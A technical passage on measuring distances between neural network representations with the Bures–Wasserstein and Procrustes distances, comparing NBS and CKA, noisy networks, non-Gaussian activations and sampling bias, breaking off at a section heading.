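If one layer is narrower, we can add columns of zeros to its activation matrix until the widths match. This does not change its Gram matrix, so the result still holds. Williams and colleagues had suggested such padding to compare networks of different sizes. Harvey and colleagues point out that it is unnecessary, since both the Gram matrices and the singular values of C can be computed for any pair of widths. The triangle inequality also holds for networks of different widths, because the Bures–Wasserstein distance satisfies it.

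Mathematicians had already found a similar connection. *Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that the Procrustes distance depends only on the Gram matrices, and interprets it as a Wasserstein distance in a more general, infinite-dimensional setting. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge this work and suggest that researchers in machine learning and neuroscience had overlooked it. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) uses this connection to relate the Procrustes distance to differences between the signals that linear decoders extract from two networks.

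The distance between Gram matrices is also a Wasserstein distance between Gaussians, but in a space with one coordinate per input. Each point in this space is a possible unit, described by its responses to all M inputs. Khosla and Williams's soft matching distance is computed by transporting one model's actual units onto the other's in the same space, so the distance between Gram matrices is roughly its Gaussian version.

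The matrix C is often the easiest to work with. For 50,000 inputs, each Gram matrix takes up about 20 gigabytes in double precision, but C for two layers of 1,000 units takes up only 8 megabytes. C also makes the effect of adding inputs easier to see, because C and the two feature covariances converge to their true values, and so the distance does too, while the Gram matrices keep getting larger. If instead the number of units grows while the inputs stay fixed, Harvey and colleagues show that K_X/N and K_Y/N converge. This case matters to neuroscientists, who may record a few hundred cells from a much larger brain region.

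### Equal covariances, different responses

Two networks can have identical feature covariances and still respond very differently to individual inputs. Suppose networks X and Y receive the same four inputs, and Y gives the same responses as X except that those to inputs 1 and 3 are swapped.

| Input | Response of X | Response of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2√2, 0) | (0, √2) |
| 2 | (−2√2, 0) | (−2√2, 0) |
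| 3 | (0, √2) | (2√2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −√2) | (0, −√2) |

Both feature covariances are diag(4, 1), so the distance between them is 0, but the networks group the inputs differently. The responses to inputs 1 and 2 are about 5.66 apart in X, at opposite ends of the cloud, and about 3.16 apart in Y.

The Gram matrices do reflect this difference. For these responses, C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0.5), with singular values 2.5 and 0. Each Gram matrix has trace 5, so the squared Procrustes distance is 5 + 5 − 2 · 2.5 = 5. The largest value for two networks with these traces is 10, reached when C is zero. Rotating Y cannot bring it closer to X here, since subtracting Y from X without rotation also gives an average squared difference of 5.

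The Gram comparison uses the C that the networks actually produce on the shared inputs and optimises only over rotations of the units, whereas the feature comparison uses the best C that the two covariances allow.

There is another way to see this, using the link that Bhatia and colleagues describe between the Bures–Wasserstein distance and the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If both networks have processed M inputs, then

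d²(Σ_X, Σ_Y) = the minimum, over all orthogonal R, of ‖X − RY‖² / M.

R multiplies Y on the left, so it mixes the rows, which correspond to inputs. In the Procrustes distance between networks, Q multiplies Y on the right and mixes the columns, which correspond to units. Swapping two inputs is one choice of R, so it does not change the distance between feature covariances.

To check whether a layer is collapsing onto a few directions, a researcher needs only the feature covariance, which does not record which input produced which response. But a distance of zero does not mean that the networks represent the inputs in the same way. It does not even mean that their activations have the same distribution, as *Geometric Decomposition of Generative Feature Shift* (2026) points out.

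### Normalised Bures similarity and CKA

Researchers often prefer a score between 0 and 1 to a distance. The normalised Bures similarity (NBS) divides the cross term by its largest possible value:

NBS = tr((K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½) / √(tr K_X · tr K_Y).

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, treated as long vectors:

CKA = tr(K_X K_Y) / √(tr K_X² · tr K_Y²).

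Both scores are 1 if the Gram matrices are equal up to an overall scale, and 0 if C is zero. In the example with swapped responses, NBS is 2.5/5 = 0.5 and CKA is 6.25/17, or about 0.37.

Muzellec and Cuturi introduced NBS to compare word representations. Tang, Maddox and colleagues were among the first to use it on neural networks, in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* (2020). They chose NBS and CKA because rotating, reordering or uniformly rescaling the units changes neither score. Both scores require Gram matrices of the same size, so both networks need the same number of inputs.

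Tang and colleagues avoid this problem with a random projection that combines the inputs into a fixed number of groups. Their bound on the resulting error in CKA applies only when both networks process the same inputs and use the same projection. With two unrelated datasets, group 5 from one has no particular connection to group 5 from the other, and they say a theoretical guarantee is hard to give in this case.

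Dividing out the scale is especially useful for comparing layers of different widths. Suppose a second layer contains two copies of every unit in the first. The entries of its Gram matrix are twice as large, so the squared Procrustes distance between the layers is (√2 − 1)², or about 17%, of the first layer's total variance, even though the copies add no information about the inputs. NBS and CKA divide out the scale, so both are 1.

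If we scale both Gram matrices to have trace 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 NBS. This makes 1 − NBS half a squared distance, so it can violate the triangle inequality. The angle whose cosine is NBS satisfies the inequality. For networks of equal width, Harvey and colleagues show that this angle equals the Riemannian shape distance, a measure from the statistical study of shapes. In the example, the angle is 60 degrees.

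CKA is similarly related to the ordinary straight-line distance between Gram matrices. This simpler geometry can cause problems when optimising CKA directly, because extending the straight line between two Gram matrices beyond one of them can produce a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix can have. Harvey and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether the straight-line geometry is good enough, and do not conclude that the Bures geometry is better in general.

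#### How far the scores can diverge

If C has singular values s₁, s₂, …, the numerator is s₁ + s₂ + … for NBS and s₁² + s₂² + … for CKA. CKA therefore gives much more weight than NBS to the strongest shared directions.

For example, suppose each of two layers has one direction with variance 10 and 90 directions with variance 1. The layers respond identically to every input along the strong direction, but their responses along the weak directions are uncorrelated. NBS is 10/100 = 0.1, because the layers share a tenth of their variance. CKA is 100/190, or about 0.53, because it squares the variances, which gives the strong direction more weight.

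NBS can also be higher than CKA. Suppose two layers respond to the inputs along the same 101 directions. The first has variance 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the others, while the second has variance 1 in all of them. NBS is then about 0.77 and CKA about 0.20. Someone using CKA might call the earlier pair of layers moderately similar and this pair dissimilar, while someone using NBS would conclude the opposite.

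Harvey and colleagues derive limits on this disagreement. If the Gram matrices have ranks r_X and r_Y, then

CKA / √(r_X r_Y) ≤ NBS² ≤ min(r_X, r_Y) · CKA.

When both ranks are 1, NBS² equals CKA. In the four-input example both ranks are 2, so a CKA of 0.37 means NBS² is between 0.18 and 0.74, and its actual value is 0.25. For the layers with one strong direction and 90 weak ones, both ranks are 91. The upper limit then exceeds 1 whenever CKA is above 0.011, which makes it useless. Wide layers usually have high-rank Gram matrices, so these bounds are too loose for most practical comparisons.

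There is a closer relationship if we compute CKA from the square roots of the Gram matrices. Call the result CKA½. Then

1 − √(1 − NBS²) ≤ CKA½ ≤ NBS,

whatever the ranks. The upper limit has a simple explanation. Many different activation matrices have the same Gram matrix, and NBS is the largest cosine between any activation matrix with Gram matrix K_X and any with Gram matrix K_Y (up to the constant factor in K). The square roots K_X^½ and K_Y^½ are one such pair, and CKA½ is the cosine between them, so it cannot exceed the largest. Tang and colleagues had stated the same inequality in an equivalent form.

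In the four-input example, CKA½ is 0.45, just below the NBS of 0.5. If the NBS were 0.9, CKA½ would be between 0.56 and 0.9. These limits are useful in theory, but they can't be used to convert a published CKA score into NBS, because ordinary CKA uses the Gram matrices themselves.

Harvey and colleagues also compared the scores in a simulation. They drew pairs of random 10-by-10 matrices to serve as the square roots of Gram matrices. In some pairs the two matrices were independent, and in others the second was the first plus a random matrix. The scores did not have a one-to-one relationship and could differ by a factor of two or three. The random matrices came from Wishart distributions, a standard model for sample covariances, with so few degrees of freedom that their ranks were well below 10. Real layers may behave differently. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the scores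 are not interchangeable than of how much they differ in practice.

### Comparing eigenvalues alone

Some models share neither coordinates nor inputs. We can still rotate one feature covariance to bring it as close as possible to the other. Meugang Toukam, von Renesse and Storn (2026), in *Dynamical Optimal Transport with so(d)-Invariance*, give a closed formula for the distance that remains. If a₁, a₂, … are the eigenvalues of Σ_X in order of size, and b₁, b₂, … are those of Σ_Y, then

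the minimum, over all orthogonal Q, of d²(Σ_X, QᵀΣ_YQ) = (√a₁ − √b₁)² + (√a₂ − √b₂)² + …

We can prove this by writing each covariance in terms of its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. After rotation, the cross term is the sum of the singular values of D_X^½ Θ D_Y^½, where D_X and D_Y are diagonal matrices of eigenvalues and Θ is an orthogonal matrix that depends on Q. By a standard inequality, this sum is at most √(a₁b₁) + √(a₂b₂) + …, with equality when Θ is the identity. The best rotation therefore lines up the two ellipsoids' longest axes, their second longest axes, and so on.

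For general distributions, this problem has no known closed formula, and existing algorithms typically alternate between finding a transport plan and finding a rotation. Meugang Toukam and colleagues call the resulting distance the Procrustes–Wasserstein distance. It differs from the similarly named Procrustes distance between networks, which keeps each response paired with the input that produced it.

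Once we allow any rotation, the distance depends only on the eigenvalues. Any cloud is at distance 0 from a rotated copy of itself, so the distance between diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4) becomes 0. A cloud with variance 2.5 in every direction has the same total variance as those two but different eigenvalues, and its squared distance from each is (2 − √2.5)² + (1 − √2.5)², or about 0.51.

The following table gives the squared distance, under each comparison, between network X from the four-input example and a modified copy of it. In the last row, the copy's units are rescaled so that each has variance 2.5.

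| Change to the copy | Direct subtraction | Feature covariances | Gram matrices | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the responses to inputs 1 and 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Give both units variance 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The eigenvalue distance is never larger than the feature or Gram distance, and neither of those is larger than the result of direct subtraction. For the feature covariances, subtraction gives the distance under one transport plan, which sends each response to the other network's response to the same input, and the best plan cannot give a larger distance. For the Gram matrices, subtraction leaves Y unrotated, which is one of the options for Q. Since Σ and K have the same nonzero eigenvalues, the eigenvalue distance is a lower bound for both.

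This makes the eigenvalues useful for a quick check, because if two models' eigenvalues are far apart, their representations must be far apart by every other measure in the table. Close eigenvalues are much weaker evidence that the representations are similar, since two networks trained on unrelated tasks could spread their variance over directions in the same proportions without having anything else in common.

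### Networks with noisy responses

So far, each input has produced a single response, but in some networks the response is partly random. Variational autoencoders, for example, turn each image into a probability distribution over codes, and biological neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Adding noise to the inputs of an ordinary network also makes the responses of its hidden layers partly random.

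Comparing only average responses leaves out this noise, which affects how well a network can tell inputs apart. If the average responses to two images are a fixed distance apart, noise along the line between them makes the images easy to confuse, while noise at right angles to that line has little effect.

Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, extend the Procrustes distance to such networks. For each input z, they run the network repeatedly and fit a Gaussian with mean μ(z) and covariance Γ(z) to its responses. This covariance describes the noise around one input, whereas Σ describes variation between inputs. The squared distance between networks X and Y is

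the minimum, over all orthogonal T, of the average over inputs of ‖μ_X(z) − Tμ_Y(z)‖² + d²(Γ_X(z), TΓ_Y(z)Tᵀ).

The two terms inside the average add up to the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the Gaussians for that input, after rotation. The same T must apply to every input because it corrects for the arbitrary orientation of the network's units. A separate rotation for each input would destroy the relationships between responses. Without noise, only the means remain, and the result is the ordinary Procrustes distance, uncentred unless we first subtract each network's overall mean.

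One reason to choose the 2-Wasserstein distance was that, as two distributions shrink to different points, the distance between them approaches the distance between the points. The KL divergence instead grows without bound, so it would not give a sensible value for networks with very little noise.

To find T, Duong and colleagues use the form of the Bures–Wasserstein distance that minimises the difference between Γ_X^½ and Γ_Y^½U over orthogonal matrices U. They warn against confusing U with T, since each input has its own U as part of the formula for the distance between covariances, while T aligns the networks as a whole. Their algorithm alternates between updating T and updating all the Us, and each update is an ordinary Procrustes problem with an exact solution. The computation per round grows in proportion to MN³, assuming more inputs than units. No update can increase the distance,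 but alternating methods like this one can stop at a solution that isn't the best overall.

Researchers can also vary how much the noise counts. Duong and colleagues multiply the term for the means by α and the term for the covariances by 2 − α, where α is between 0 and 2. Setting α to 1 gives the 2-Wasserstein version, setting it to 2 uses only the means, and setting it to 0 uses only the noise covariances.

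A test of these settings used 99 artificial networks with two units and five inputs. Every network had the same average responses, spaced along a diagonal line. Each network's noise had one of 11 correlations and one of 9 scales, and each network had its own random rotation. With α = 1, a two-dimensional map of the distances recovered the 11-by-9 grid. With α = 2, it did not, because the networks differed only in their noise. CKA and other measures that use only average responses failed for the same reason.

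Using the noise alone (α = 0) also failed to distinguish networks with opposite correlations, because a 90-degree rotation turns an ellipse with positive correlation into one with negative correlation. Including the means solves the problem because the same rotation would move the average responses off their line. The networks were built to show this effect, so the test is weak evidence of how often it occurs in trained models. But it shows that the means and covariances can be much more informative together than separately.

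The closed formula assumes that the responses to each input are Gaussian. This is exactly true for the codes of standard variational autoencoders and an approximation for most other networks. Duong and colleagues also offer a version that uses the energy distance, which compares average distances between samples and does not need this assumption.

### Choosing a comparison

Two checkpoints of one training run usually share coordinates and can process the same inputs, so every comparison is possible, and using more than one can help explain what changed. If the feature covariances are far apart but the Gram matrices are close, most of the change is probably a rotation or a permutation of units. If the feature covariances are close but the Gram matrices are far apart, the cloud of representations has kept its overall shape while individual inputs have moved within it.

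For other pairs of models, there is less choice. The table lists a suitable starting point for each common case.

| Comparison | What to compare | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one training run | Feature covariances, divided by their traces if overall scale does not matter | Units usually keep their places during training |
| A model and its fine-tuned copy | Feature covariances, or only the variances if cost is a problem | The copy starts with the original's coordinates and usually keeps them |
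| Two layers of one residual stream | Feature covariances | All layers read from and add to the same coordinates |
| Independently trained models of equal width | Gram matrices on the same inputs | The order and orientation of the units are arbitrary |
| Models of different widths | Gram matrices on the same inputs, usually through NBS | The matrices have the same size, and the score removes differences in total variance |
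| Networks with noisy responses | A Gaussian for each input, with one rotation for the whole network | Average responses leave out differences in the noise |
| Models with neither shared coordinates nor shared inputs | Ordered eigenvalues of the feature covariances | Nothing links the units or the individual responses of the two models |

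## What the distance says when activations are not Gaussian

When activations are not Gaussian, the Bures–Wasserstein distance between their covariances is only a lower bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of activations, and the gap can be zero or very large.

### A lower bound for any two distributions

Take two centred distributions with finite covariances A and B. Gelbrich (1990), in *On a Formula for the L2 Wasserstein Metric between Measures*, proved that

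W₂² ≥ d²(A, B),

whatever the shapes of the distributions. This inequality is known as Gelbrich's bound, although it also follows from Dowson and Landau's earlier work, as Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023), in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors*, point out. The derivation of the formula already contains the proof, since its upper limit on tr C holds for distributions of any shape.

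For two clouds of M activations each, there is a shorter proof that the distance between the feature covariances is at most W₂. The best transport plan between clouds of equal size pairs their points one to one, so W₂² is the minimum of ‖X − RY‖²/M over permutation matrices R. The squared distance between the feature covariances is the minimum of the same expression over all orthogonal matrices R. This second minimum cannot be larger than the first, because every permutation matrix is orthogonal.

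Covariances alone can't give a better bound, because Gaussians with covariances A and B are exactly d(A, B) apart. Other distributions can be exactly this far apart too. If A is invertible, applying the linear map T from the formula's derivation to any distribution with covariance A gives a distribution with covariance B at distance d(A, B) from the original. So d(A, B) is the distance from the original distribution to the nearest one with covariance B.

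W₂² is at least d²(A, B) and, because the two distributions can be paired independently, at most tr A + tr B. When the covariances are equal, these bounds are 0 and 2 tr A.

The distance between two checkpoints' covariances is therefore only a lower bound on the root-mean-square change in the centred activations. If the covariances are 5 apart, the change must be at least 5, but if they are 0.1 apart, it may be 0.1 or much more.

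Keeping only the variances gives a weaker but still valid bound. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Independent Elliptical Distributions Minimize Their W2 Wasserstein Distance from Independent Elliptical Distributions*, show that when one covariance is diagonal, the squared difference between each unit's two standard deviations, summed over units, is also a lower bound on W₂². Neither covariance needs to be diagonal, because any coupling of two clouds also couples each unit's responses. The variance-only distances used in some fine-tuning experiments are therefore also lower bounds.

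### Equal variances, different distributions

In one dimension, we can calculate the gap exactly. Let F⁻¹(u) be the value below which a fraction u of the first distribution lies, and G⁻¹(u) the same for the second. Then

W₂² = ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u))² du,

which amounts to pairing the two distributions in order. According to *Wasserstein metric* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Gini gave this formula for empirical distributions in 1914, and Salvemini and Dall'Aglio later proved it more generally.

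Suppose one unit responds with −1 or 1, each half the time, like a fair coin, and another unit's responses follow a standard Gaussian. Both have variance 1, so the Bures–Wasserstein distance is 0. In the true best plan, the lower half of the Gaussian goes to −1 and the upper half to 1. Expanding the square gives 1 for each variance, minus twice the average product of the paired values. That average is the mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian, √(2/π), and so

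W₂² = 2 − 2√(2/π) ≈ 0.40.

The largest possible value for two distributions with variance 1 is 2, so the formula misses a fifth of the range.

Rare, strong responses can produce a much larger gap. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for 99% of inputs, 10 for 0.5% and −10 for the other 0.5%, so its variance is also 1. Pairing its responses in order with those of the coin-like unit gives an average product of only 0.1, so W₂² is 1.8. If we make the nonzero responses rarer and stronger while keeping the variance at 1, W₂² approaches 2.

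These gaps add up in wider layers. If one layer has 1,000 independent coin-like units and another has 1,000 independent Gaussian ones, the Bures–Wasserstein distance between the layers is still 0, but their squared Wasserstein distance is about 404, compared with a total variance of 1,000 in each layer.

Rotation is another source of error. Hamm and Korzeniowski compared clouds in the plane with their rotated copies and found that the covariance bound was close to the true distance in many cases. But the bound can also miss the difference entirely. Suppose two independent units each take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, so the responses lie at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). Rotating this cloud by 45 degrees moves them to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), so each unit now takes three values instead of two. Both covariances are the identity matrix, so the formula gives 0. The squared distance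 from any corner to any point of the rotated cloud is at least 4 − 2√2, and a one-to-one pairing achieves this, so W₂² is about 1.17. For a Gaussian with the same covariance, 0 would be correct, because rotation leaves that distribution unchanged.

### When the formula stays exact

The formula is exact whenever the linear map T turns the first distribution into the second, even if neither is Gaussian. Suppose training multiplies each unit's centred responses by a positive factor that may differ between units. T is then the diagonal matrix of those factors, and the formula is exact even for units that take only two values or have rare spikes.

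Elliptical distributions are a more general case. Their density contours are ellipsoids, as a Gaussian's are, but their tails can be heavier or lighter. Ansari and Rüschendorf (2026), in *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions*, write a centred elliptical random vector in N dimensions as

x = rLu,

where u is a direction drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, r is a random length drawn independently of u, and L is a matrix with LLᵀ = A. They scale r so that the average of r² is N, which makes the covariance of x equal to A. The distribution of r is called the radial law. L determines the shape of the ellipsoids, and the radial law determines how the points are spread between the centre and the tails.

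Applying T gives Tx = r(TL)u, which has covariance B and the same radial law as x. Covariance and radial law together determine a centred elliptical distribution, so Tx has the target distribution exactly when x and the target have the same radial law. Gelbrich proved that the formula is exact in this case.

Heavy tails alone therefore don't make the formula inexact. The multivariate Student t with three degrees of freedom has much heavier tails than a Gaussian, but the formula gives the exact distance between any two such distributions. It is not exact when the tails of the two distributions differ.

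### The extra cost of different tails

Ansari and Rüschendorf found what has to be added when the radial laws differ. Their result uses the Bures matrix,

H = (A^½BA^½)^½,

whose trace appears in the cross term of the formula. If A and B are invertible, we can write x = A^½z and y = A^−½Hw, where z and w are whitened versions of x and y, meaning that their covariances are the identity matrix. For any coupling,

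average of ‖x − y‖² = tr A + tr B − 2 × average of zᵀHw,

average of (z − w)ᵀH(z − w) = 2 tr H − 2 × average of zᵀHw.

Subtracting one line from the other leaves tr A + tr B − 2 tr H, which is d²(A, B). This does not depend on the coupling, so minimising over couplings gives

W₂² = d²(A, B) + E,

where E is the smallest possible average of (z − w)ᵀH(z − w).

The argument so far hasn't assumed that the distributions are elliptical. E measures the movement needed to turn one whitened cloud into the other, with movement along each eigenvector of H weighted by its eigenvalue. For the coin and the Gaussian, H is 1 and E is the missing 0.40.

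If the distributions are elliptical, both whitened clouds are spherically symmetric and can differ only in their radial distributions. Ansari and Rüschendorf show that some optimal plan preserves each point's direction within every group of axes that share an eigenvalue of H and changes only its length there. This leaves a transport problem with one dimension for each distinct eigenvalue. If H is λ times the identity, the problem is one-dimensional, and E is λ times the squared Wasserstein distance between the radial distributions. Most other cases have no closed formula, so Ansari and Rüschendorf derive upper and lower bounds.

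One of their examples compares a Gaussian with a Student t with three degrees of freedom in 100 dimensions. H has 20 eigenvalues of 300 and 80 of 50, so its trace is 10,000. They estimate that E is about 3,300, and their bounds place it between 3,213 and 3,339. The earlier bounds placed it only between 0 and 3,477.

E depends on the covariances only through the eigenvalues of H, so the same figure applies to many pairs of matrices. In the simplest pair, A = B, so H = A and each cloud has a total variance of 10,000. The Bures–Wasserstein distance is 0, but the true squared distance is about 3,300, a third of either cloud's variance. The true distance is therefore about 57, while the root-mean-square distance of the points from the centre is 100. Someone who looked only at the covariances would conclude that the two layers had the same distribution.

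The gap is this large because most points in the two clouds lie at different distances from the centre. After whitening, nearly all the Gaussian's points lie between about 8.5 and 11.5 from the centre. The median distance for the Student t is only about 6.5, and rare points much further out make up the rest of its variance. Turning the Gaussian cloud into the Student t cloud therefore requires moving most points inwards and a few a long way out.

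The table gives E as a percentage of the trace of H, using Ansari and Rüschendorf's estimates for matrices with two distinct eigenvalues.

| Distributions compared | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian and Student t (3 degrees of freedom) | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| Gaussian and uniform on a sphere | 19% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Uniform on a sphere and uniform in a ball | 9% | 0.5% | 0.006% |

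In a million dimensions, the figure in the first row rises to 40%. The figures in the other two rows shrink as the dimension grows, because almost all points in a high-dimensional Gaussian or uniform ball lie at nearly the same distance from the centre, much like points on a sphere. Among these examples, only heavy tails cause a serious error in high dimensions. Smaller differences in the tails can matter too. Between Student t distributions with three and five degrees of freedom, E is still about 8% of the trace in 100 dimensions.

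For a fixed trace, E is largest when the eigenvalues of H are all equal. When Ansari and Rüschendorf replaced the two-level matrix with one whose eigenvalues fall off as 1, ¼, 1/9 and so on, the bounds for the Gaussian and the Student t in 100 dimensions fell to between 2,098 and 2,281.

These percentages are a guide to the effect of different tails, but they don't apply directly to a layer whose responses form separate clusters or rare spikes along individual units. Such distributions aren't elliptical, so after whitening they can differ in the directions of their points as well as the lengths.

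The triangle inequality limits the error for any distributions. The true 2-Wasserstein distance between two clouds differs from d(A, B) by at most the sum of each cloud's distance from the Gaussian with the same covariance. This limit can be much larger than the actual error. For example, two identical clouds with heavy tails may both be far from Gaussian, but d(A, B) and the true distance are both zero.

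### What closeness still guarantees

A small Bures–Wasserstein distance does guarantee some similarity between two layers, even if their activations are far from Gaussian. In an appendix, Krishnagopal proves a bound for quadratic statistics such as the share of a layer's variance that lies in a chosen set of directions. In general, a normalised quadratic statistic has the form

average of xᵀSx / average of ‖x‖²,

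where S is a symmetric matrix and x is centred. If S projects onto a subspace, this is the share of variance in that subspace.

Let ρ and τ be the two feature covariances, each divided by its trace, and let δ be the Bures–Wasserstein distance between them, which is at most √2. If no eigenvalue of S exceeds s in absolute value, the statistic differs between the layers by at most

2sδ√(1 − δ²/4) ≤ 2sδ.

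The proof compares the statistic's values for the two layers, tr(Sρ) and tr(Sτ). They differ by at most s times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of ρ − τ. The Fuchs–van de Graaf inequality from quantum information theory limits that sum to 2√(1 − f²), where f is the trace of the Bures matrix of ρ and τ. Since ρ and τ both have trace 1, f = 1 − δ²/2, and substituting this gives the bound.

For shares of variance, the bound is twice as large as it needs to be. Subtracting half the identity from S lowers both layers' statistics by ½, so their difference stays the same, but the largest absolute eigenvalue falls from 1 to ½. If the distance is 0.1, the share of variance in any subspace therefore differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two layers.

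The guarantee is much weaker at larger distances. In the runs Krishnagopal used to test invariance, the distance between the start and end of training averaged about 1.01. At that distance, the share of variance in a subspace could differ by as much as 87 percentage points.

Krishnagopal also notes that the result doesn't directly control labels, higher moments or accuracy on later tasks. For example, the coin and the Gaussian have identical quadratic statistics, but a unit in the next layer that responds only to values above 1.5 would never respond to the coin and would respond to the Gaussian about 6.7% of the time.

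#### Linear decoding

A different guarantee holds for Gram matrices. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* compares what linear decoders can extract from two networks. A linear decoder predicts a target, such as the size of an object in each image, from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The paper considers several penalties on large weights. Under one of them, the predictions from network X take the especially simple form K_Xt / tr K_X, where t is the list of target values for the M inputs.

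Now draw the targets at random, with variance 1 and no correlation between inputs. Let D be the average squared difference between the two networks' predictions, summed over inputs. D equals the squared Frobenius distance between the Gram matrices after dividing each by its trace. If P is the Procrustes distance between the networks after the same scaling, then

P⁴/q ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/q.

Here q is the participation ratio of the difference between the scaled Gram matrices: the square of the sum of the difference's absolute eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It is roughly the number of dimensions in which the matrices differ. Since q is at least 2, a small Procrustes distance always means that the predictions are close on average. The proof uses the Fuchs–van de Graaf approach again, but does not require the matrices to have trace 1 or the activations to be Gaussian.

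The four-input example of two networks with swapped responses shows how this differs from the guarantee for feature covariances. Those networks have identical feature covariances, so all their quadratic statistics agree. After scaling, however, P² is 1 and q is 2, so D must be between 0.5 and 1.5. It is actually 0.86, and the maximum for any two networks is 2. Linear decoders for the same task would often make different predictions from the two networks.

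The converse guarantee is weaker, because D can be small even when P is large. Suppose each network spreads its variance evenly over 25 directions in the space of inputs, and the two sets of directions are orthogonal. P² then takes its maximum value of 2, but q is 50 and D is only 0.08. D is small because each network's predictions are small, with summed squares that average only 0.04. The decoders do not nearly agree, and CKA, which corrects for the size of the predictions, is 0.

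The result is also limited because it averages over random targets. Real targets usually take similar values for similar inputs, but random ones do not. Two networks could be close on average and still differ on the task a researcher cares about. The guarantee also covers only linear decoders, so we can infer little from it about what a later nonlinear layer could extract.

### A distance between matrices or between distributions

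Duong and colleagues argue that the formula can be used as a metric on means and covariances even when the responses aren't Gaussian, although it then no longer equals the 2-Wasserstein distance. On this view, the Gaussian assumption is just one way to derive a useful distance between matrices. Without it, the distance is still symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality and keeps its guarantees for quadratic statistics.

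This argument is especially strong for Gram matrices, because the distance between them equals the Procrustes distance whatever the distribution of the activations.

When activations are not Gaussian, the distance between feature covariances measures only the least movement that the change in covariance requires. Turning one cloud of activations into the other may require more. It seems reasonable to use the distance for claims about variances and correlations, but calling it "the Wasserstein distance between the activations" would be misleading.

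Comparing the lengths of whitened activations can reveal some of what the covariances miss. After whitening both clouds, we sort the lengths of the activations in each and calculate the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the two sorted lists. Multiplying the square of this distance by the smallest eigenvalue of H gives a lower bound on E, whether or not the distributions are elliptical. If that eigenvalue is tiny, the bound will be too, but a clear difference between the sorted lengths still shows that the two clouds have different shapes. The check requires more inputs than units, because otherwise the covariances are singular and the clouds cannot be fully whitened.

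## How many inputs the estimate needs

The distance is defined for true covariances, but researchers only have sample covariances from a limited number of inputs. Putting these into the formula gives the plug-in estimate. This estimate is systematically too large when the feature covariances come from two independent samples, and too small when the Procrustes distance is used to compare representations of the same inputs.

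### Independent samples: too far apart

Two samples from the same distribution have slightly different covariances. Since a distance cannot be negative, these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Tiomoko and Couillet (2019), in *Random Matrix-Improved Estimation of the Wasserstein Distance between two Centered Gaussian Distributions*, measured the effect in a simulation that drew 1,024 Gaussian vectors with one covariance and 2,048 with another, averaged over 100 trials. The first four columns of this table are theirs. All values are squared distances divided by the number of dimensions.

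| Dimensions | True value | Plug-in | Corrected | Plug-in minus truth | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0233 | 0.0339 | 0.0234 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 128 | 0.0239 | 0.0667 | 0.0244 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| 512 | 0.0241 | 0.1953 | 0.0245 | 0.171 | 0.188 |

In 512 dimensions, the plug-in estimate of the squared distance is about eight times the true value. The corresponding unsquared distances are 10.0 for the estimate and 3.5 for the true value.

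The rule of thumb in the last column comes from a short calculation. Suppose both true covariances are the identity, so that the true distance is 0, and write the sample covariances as I + Δ₁ and I + Δ₂. If the errors are small, the square root of I + Δ is about I + Δ/2, and the squared distance is about

‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖² / 4.

For Gaussian activations and n₁ inputs, each off-diagonal entry of Δ₁ has variance 1/n₁ and each diagonal entry has variance 2/n₁. There are N(N − 1) of the former and N of the latter, so the squared entries of Δ₁ sum to N(N + 1)/n₁ on average. The same holds for Δ₂ with n₂ inputs. The two errors are independent, so their contributions add. Dividing by N gives

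excess per dimension ≈ (N + 1)/4 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The rule overshoots Tiomoko and Couillet's results by roughly a tenth, mainly because their covariances are not quite the identity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, derive a more general version for Gaussian data when one of the two covariances is known exactly. Let h₁, h₂, … be the eigenvalues of the Bures matrix (A^½BA^½)^½. The leading part of the total excess is then

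(1/n) × the sum of hᵢhⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ) over all pairs with i ≤ j.

With two independent samples, 1/n becomes 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. For the 512-dimensional example this gives about 0.17 per dimension, very close to the simulation.

The general version matters for real layers because their variances are usually far from equal. The next table applies it to two independent samples from the same layer of 4,096 units. The true distance is 0, and each entry is the expected estimate of the squared distance, as a percentage of the layer's total variance.

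| Inputs per sample | All variances equal | Variances fall as 1, ½, ⅓, … | 100 equal variances, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 200,000 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Taking the square root turns an excess of 4.1% into a distance of about 20% of the layer's root-mean-square response. The number of units is a poor guide to the number of inputs needed, since a wide layer that uses only 100 directions behaves like a layer of 100 units. *Optimal Transport with Heterogeneously Missing Data* (2025) gives a related error bound, which depends on the effective dimension (the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue) rather than the number of units.

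Distances that use only each unit's variance avoid most of the problem. They compare units one at a time, so the excess per unit is about ½ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), regardless of the layer's width. For 4,096 units of equal variance, that is about 1/2,000 of the excess for full covariances.

### A wrong ranking at 50,000 samples

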